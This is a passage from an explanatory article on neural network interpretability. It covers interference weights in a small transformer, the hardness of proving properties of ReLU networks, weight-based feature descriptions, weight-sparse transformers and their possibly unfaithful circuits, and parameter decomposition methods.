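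Turner and colleagues blame the choice of basis, the units between which they calculate the weights. They suggest that the model may sort tokens into groups, such as languages or parts of speech, and apply simple rules to the groups. For example, a token that ends a word should raise the probability of every token that begins one. If there are 1,000 tokens of each kind, a table of token-to-token weights needs a million entries for this rule, and all of them may be helpful. The same rule takes 2,001 weights if there is one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word": 1,000 into the first unit, one between the units and 1,000 out of the second.

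This would explain how a model with 2.9 million parameters can have tens of millions of helpful virtual weights, because many of them would repeat the same rule. But the researchers haven't found a basis in which the model becomes sparse, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They also note that some of their transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably do too.

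One alternative is to decompose the parameters themselves, writing the weights as a sum of simple components, of which only a few matter on any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applies this approach to a language model. An early version recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some with superposition. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that nobody has checked whether the approach separates real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known. Turner and colleagues expect interference between these components too, because they also communicate through the residual stream.

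The basis may also be simpler than most researchers assume. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that most neurons in large language models represent one central concept, which would make neurons the network's natural units. The post also reports sharp disagreement about how much this changes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features were single neurons, but it also describes features for the word "red" that combine several neurons, each with more than one meaning. In any case, neither interpretable neurons nor better features would remove interference.

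Another option is to train a model in which most ordinary weights are zero from the start. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) removes single weights from such a model and measures the KL divergence at each token and the change in average loss, much as in the one-layer study. A language model then writes a short program to predict when each weight matters, and the method tests the program by switching the weight on and off as it predicts. However, Turner and colleagues cite work by Drori in which circuits from weight-sparse models were small and easy to interpret but could misrepresent what the model computed.

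### How far the results extend

The study shows that interference weights exist in a trained transformer, but it gives little idea of how common they are in large ones. The model has only one layer, so there is no long series of later components to amplify or cancel a component's output. It also has no normalisation, so each virtual weight has a fixed scale. The model was still improving when training stopped, so some of its harmful weights might have shrunk with more training.

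The compute required rises steeply with model size. Even for this one-layer model, the researchers didn't have enough compute to measure the helpfulness of all 331 million weights. They think both scores may remain useful in larger models for weights that end at a logit, but that other connections will need substitutes that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

Effectiveness also only approximates the KL divergence, and the approximation can be poor when a weight makes the model nearly certain. For example, if a weight adds 4 to a token's logit and brings its probability to 0.99, the formula gives 0.08 nats. Without the weight, the probability would fall to 0.64, so the true divergence is 0.39 nats.

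*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used a similar approximation to predict the effect of removing single sparse autoencoder features from a larger model, Pythia-410M. Across 303 removals, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation. This supports the formula but not the claims about interference, because the experiment removed features rather than the connections between them.

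No independent replication of the one-layer study seems to have appeared yet. In the closest follow-up, *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one of the 2025 toy models. They could reproduce its behaviour reliably only after they held the matrix that compresses the features constant, whereas the original researchers had trained it.

They object to judging weights by removing them one at a time, because weights can interact. If either of two weights is enough to support a prediction, removing one changes little, so both look unimportant, even though removing both would badly damage the prediction. Weights can also cancel each other out, as the position inputs to the newline feature do. Removing one of those inputs would change the feature's total much more than removing both.

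Arora and colleagues instead learn a ranking of all the weights together. Each weight starts with the same score. At every training step, the method picks a random number *k*, mostly keeps the *k* highest-scoring weights, mostly removes the rest, and adjusts the scores to reduce the resulting loss. Because *k* keeps changing, the final ranking has to work whether the network keeps many weights or few.

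In the toy network, this ranking identified individually important weights much better than weight size, ERA or TWERA did. It also sorted the interference weights well enough that removing the worst of them brought the loss below that of the intact network. Turner and colleagues suspect that no scoring method will make their one-layer model much sparser in its current basis, but they base this on the effects of single weights. A learned ranking would be a stronger test, but it would need much more compute, since the transformer has 331 million virtual weights and the toy network has 16,384.

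## What weights alone can establish, and what samples of data leave out

All the scores in the last two sections depend on a sample of text. The sample can seem unnecessary because a deterministic network's weights and architecture together fix its output for every possible input, so they must also fix which information it uses.

A network's weights determine which encoded information it uses on each input. In the small network near the start, the weights show that the first unit reads *m* only when *c* is 1, so we can't tell whether it reads *m* without knowing *c*.

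The weights do determine whether the unit reads *m* on at least one possible input, and in a network this small the answer is obvious. In a larger network, finding the answer means searching through the possible inputs. The one-layer transformer of the previous section takes up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, so it has about 10^3,699 possible full-length inputs.

Even a complete search would not show which inputs the model will receive. Two copies of a model, one deployed on French text and the other on computer code, have the same weights but may use different parts of them. Training leaves traces of the training text in the weights, but these are an unreliable guide. For example, the large weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens that never follow one another in the training set.

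### Searching for an input that opens a path

Katz, Barrett and colleagues prove in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to such problems can be checked quickly, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check this clause:

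1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*))

The result is 0 if *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, and 1 otherwise. The results for *n* clauses sum to *y*, which equals *n* only if every clause holds.

One more unit connects this to reading. Let it compute ReLU(*f* + *y* − *n*), where *f* is a signal between 0 and 1. If any clause fails, *y* is at most *n* − 1, so the unit outputs 0 for every value of *f*. If all the clauses hold, it outputs *f*. The unit therefore reads *f* on some input only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast general method for telling from the weights whether a unit can ever read a signal would also solve every puzzle of this kind. (This version assumes that the variables are exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues extend their proof to continuous inputs by adding a condition that keeps each one very close to 0 or 1.)

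NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and standard methods can quickly find a suitable input or rule one out. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, delays fixing each unit's state as long as possible and rules out many combinations by calculating limits on the units' values.

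Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions, such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict". One property required the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing and ran out of time on the other four. For another property, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input on which a network gave the wrong advice.

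Engineers had already tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations can rule out a fault, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points. A proof from the weights covers every input in the chosen region, including untested ones.

But someone has to choose the region of inputs to check. For an aircraft, physics provides sensible limits on distance and speed, but no comparable formula describes ordinary text. Scale is also an obstacle. Reluplex already struggled with some properties of networks with 300 units, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. Its architecture adds to the difficulty, because its GELU neurons don't split neatly into on and off states and it also uses softmax attention.

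### Directions that nothing can read

Some questions don't require a search because the answer is the same for every input. LayerNorm begins by subtracting the average of a vector's entries. The vector (1, 2, 6) becomes (−2, −1, 3), and so does (11, 12, 16). Adding the same number to every entry therefore doesn't change the result of the subtraction or the standard deviation that LayerNorm then divides by, so the next layer receives the same input.

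In GPT-2, every attention head and MLP layer reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm, and so does the final step that produces the logits. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input, which removes any signal written along the all-ones direction. No part of the model can read such a signal, although a decoder trained on the raw stream could recover it perfectly. This proof relies only on the architecture, and it doesn't apply to models with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

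The weights also establish that a component cannot read a direction *d* directly if its input matrix *W* gives *Wd* = 0. In GPT-2 small, a single head's value matrix responds to only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the head cannot copy anything from many directions. But a direction is unreadable by a whole layer only if none of its 12 heads can read it. Since 12 × 64 = 768, their value matrices alone can cover the entire stream, and the query matrices, key matrices and MLP neurons cover it again. Apart from the all-ones direction, there is usually no direction that the whole layer cannot read, and the question becomes how strongly each component responds.

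Exact cases are much more common inside an MLP layer. As the dispute over dormant pathways showed, the output matrix in GPT-2 small maps most dimensions of neuron activity to zero. This proves only that information in those dimensions can't pass through that matrix. If another component can read the information first, it may rewrite that information along a direction that affects later layers.

### Functions that one step cannot compute

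The earlier explanation of why addition needs lookup table features is another kind of proof, and it applies more widely. If a unit adds one contribution from a number *a* to another from a number *b*, its pre-activation *z*(*a*, *b*) satisfies, for any two values of each number,

*z*(*a*, *b*) + *z*(*a*′, *b*′) = *z*(*a*, *b*′) + *z*(*a*′, *b*)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. The four values behave like the corners of a parallelogram, where any three fix the fourth.

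For example, a unit of this kind cannot respond whenever two numbers are both odd or both even and stay off otherwise. Its input would have to exceed the threshold in both matching cases and be at or below it in both mixed cases, so the two sides of the equation could not be equal.

This holds for all possible weights, so a researcher can reject some explanations without running the model. For example, a direct connection from the number features cannot compute the last digit of the sum, however strong the connection is, so the network must contain an intermediate step.

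The argument assumes that the two numbers contribute separately. It can fail if one number changes where a head attends, or if normalisation scales the four cases differently. It also doesn't apply to gated units, because they multiply two sums. For example, if odd numbers count as 1 and even numbers as −1, the product is 1 exactly when both numbers are odd or both are even. Where the constraint applies, it doesn't determine which of the many possible two-step routes the network takes.

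### Features that respond to single tokens

Weights can also show what some features respond to. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, which automates this by describing transcoder features in terms of the tokens that activate them.

WeightLens first scores every token against a feature's encoder vector, as Dunefsky and colleagues did, and keeps the extreme outliers. It then finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds their tokens to the list. Finally, it runs the model on the candidate tokens and discards any that don't activate the feature. If no tokens remain, the feature gets no description.

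WeightLens includes the last step because strong connections don't always have the expected effect in context. This step uses more than the weights, and the transcoders were also trained on activations. But WeightLens doesn't need a large collection of text, or a language model to write the descriptions.

The weight-based method produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was highest in the early layers and fell in the middle ones, where most features depend on context. On samples of about 250 features per layer in Gemma, the descriptions were at least as good as activation-based ones at predicting which texts would activate a feature. They did worse on *purity*, which measures whether the feature stays off for other text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that many of these features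 also respond to contexts that the weights don't reveal.

One feature in layer 12 of Gemma responds to things the text has already mentioned or points back to, with cues such as "this", "former" and "latter". A list of tokens would not show this pattern, because no single token has that property. The researchers found it with a companion method, CircuitLens, which runs the model on text and traces which earlier tokens contributed to the feature through attention heads. The quality of its descriptions depends on the text used.

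None of the descriptions, whether based on weights or activations, predicted a feature's effect on the model's output well. Changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect, perhaps because other features have similar effects. WeightLens can therefore often establish what a feature reads from a single token, but not whether the model uses the feature.

### What a sample misses

Data can show that a model used a connection, but can't prove that it never will. Ameisen and colleagues used about 150 million tokens to look for pairs of features that were active together. If the model never used a connection in a sample of that size, and the tokens were independent, we could be 95% confident that it uses the connection on fewer than one token in 50 million. Over a trillion tokens, it might still use the connection about 20,000 times. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the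 real bound is weaker.

The guarantee also does not apply to other kinds of text. A sample of English novels gives no useful limit on how often a connection opens in legal contracts or computer code.

The pruning results in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* have the same problem, because they measure the average loss over text like the training data. Pruning a weight that matters enormously on one text in a million would barely change that average.

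In the pentagon of five features described earlier, activating features 1 and 3 together produces the wrong outputs. Training doesn't correct this error because the combination is rare, but an attacker could choose inputs that activate both features every time.

This is one reason to take seriously the hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues mention, that interference weights help cause adversarial examples. They think it quite likely that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights, because the weights should reveal little about what training shaped the model to do. But they aren't fully convinced, and they say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny." They also suggest that the answer may determine whether researchers can ever describe a model's mechanisms in general, instead of one prompt at a time.

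This argument seems reasonable for understanding a model's usual behaviour. It is weaker for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because the training data is only a sample, and a connection that was useless on that data can still change an output after deployment.

Weights can help identify inputs that a sample would be unlikely to contain. For example, Pearce and colleagues used the weights of their bilinear digit classifier to construct misleading patterns near the edge of the image. In an ordinary language model, however, interference makes it hard to know which of the many possible connections to test.

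### Training most weights to zero

Another approach is to train the model to have far fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At most of the points in the network, they also kept about three-quarters of the activations at zero.

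They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

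One circuit predicts whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. A neuron in the first MLP layer responds to both kinds of opening mark, while a second neuron is positive for one kind and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current token, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

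The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. The researchers think someone could work out this circuit without data from the task, since 41 connections are few enough to check. They are less hopeful about another circuit, which closes nested lists and has six channels with 283 connections. Even with almost all the weights removed, the remaining weights show only what each part could read, and the task determines which connections matter.

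The nested-list circuit let the researchers predict failures on inputs they hadn't used to find it. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then comparing the average with a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model treats it as nested. If the list grows to 40 tokens with the same two open brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the model would mistake it for a flat list. The real model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list made the model treat a flat list as nested. A sample of ordinary short lists would not have revealed either problem.

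These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, and trained maps to translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This result is preliminary and comes from two simple tasks.

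*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, argues that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights. This holds if each neuron and each channel of the stream represents one feature. According to the paper, though, concepts in the harder tasks are still spread over several nodes that also do other things, so some interference may remain.

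### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit can also solve a task differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories, mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller, and then tested whether the circuits work the way the full models do.

In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, so that the circuit had to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. This circuit was harder to find than the one for the real task, which needed only about 10 nodes, but there is no reason to expect the full model to contain any mechanism for the nonsense task.

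Some parts of the circuits also play different roles than they do in the full model. One attention head finds the name in the full model by attending strongly to it. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and still works, because the only signals it still copies are close to zero on every token except names. Another node distinguishes questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

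The most direct evidence comes from a task with two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the prompts used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second. Drori repeated the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. Many of them used only the second rule, so they agreed with the model on the sample used to find them but failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender prompts, so it cannot have relied on that rule alone.

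Normalisation is part of the explanation. Removing most of the network makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies the remaining nodes. Keeping the original scaling made the circuits much larger. It also improved their behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. He suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits. He also stresses that his results cast doubt on the search for small circuits but provide little evidence about sparse training itself.

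*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids that search by testing one weight at a time, using the short programs described in the previous section. Each program predicts where a weight matters. For the program to pass, restoring the removed weight only in those places must recover at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The program must also meet these thresholds reliably on average across ten new samples of text.

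| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps by this measure, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable description. Most of the successful programs only check for particular tokens, so weights that respond to anything more complicated would fail the test. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the researchers tested them only on the same kind of text they came from.

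### Splitting the weights into components

Dense models take far less compute to train, so researchers also look for ways to make their weights easier to read. Transcoders are one option, but they are substitutes for parts of the original model and may compute the same outputs differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logic network whose mechanism is known. Where the original computes its answer in several steps, a cross-layer transcoder can produce the same outputs by summing one-step connections, so its weights misrepresent how the original reaches its answer.

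Parameter decomposition works on the original weights instead, splitting them into simple components of which only a few should matter on any given input.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines what "matter" means here. On an input *x*, each component *c* has a causal importance *g*_c(*x*) between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the component by

*m*_c = *g*_c(*x*) + (1 − *g*_c(*x*)) *r*_c

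where *r*_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 always stays at full strength. With importance 0, its strength can take any value from 0 to 1, and with importance 0.3, any value from 0.3 to 1. The network's output should stay the same throughout. Training looks for components and importances that make this true while keeping as few components important as possible.

The components are the same for every input, but their importances vary. Even a perfect decomposition would therefore answer only part of the original question. It would list the mechanisms in the weights, but we would still need the input to find out which of them the network used.

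Partial removal is a stricter test than deleting all the unimportant components at once, because their effects can cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant components each change an output, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Deleting them all leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying each by its own random number typically shifts the output by about 0.3. But if an adversary deletes only the 50 positive ones, the output falls by 5.

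In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues add an adversary of this kind, which searches for the most damaging way to remove the components the method marked as unimportant, and a penalty that favours simpler components. Earlier versions worked mainly on toy networks or parts of a larger model, whereas this one decomposes an entire language model. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reports that circuits pruned from these components had similar problems to Drori's, and recommends the same remedy.

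The adversary should make it much harder for a decomposition to hide a mechanism that the model uses on the tested texts. But it searches only over which components to remove, and the researchers still choose the texts. A component that is unimportant on all of those texts may be important on another.
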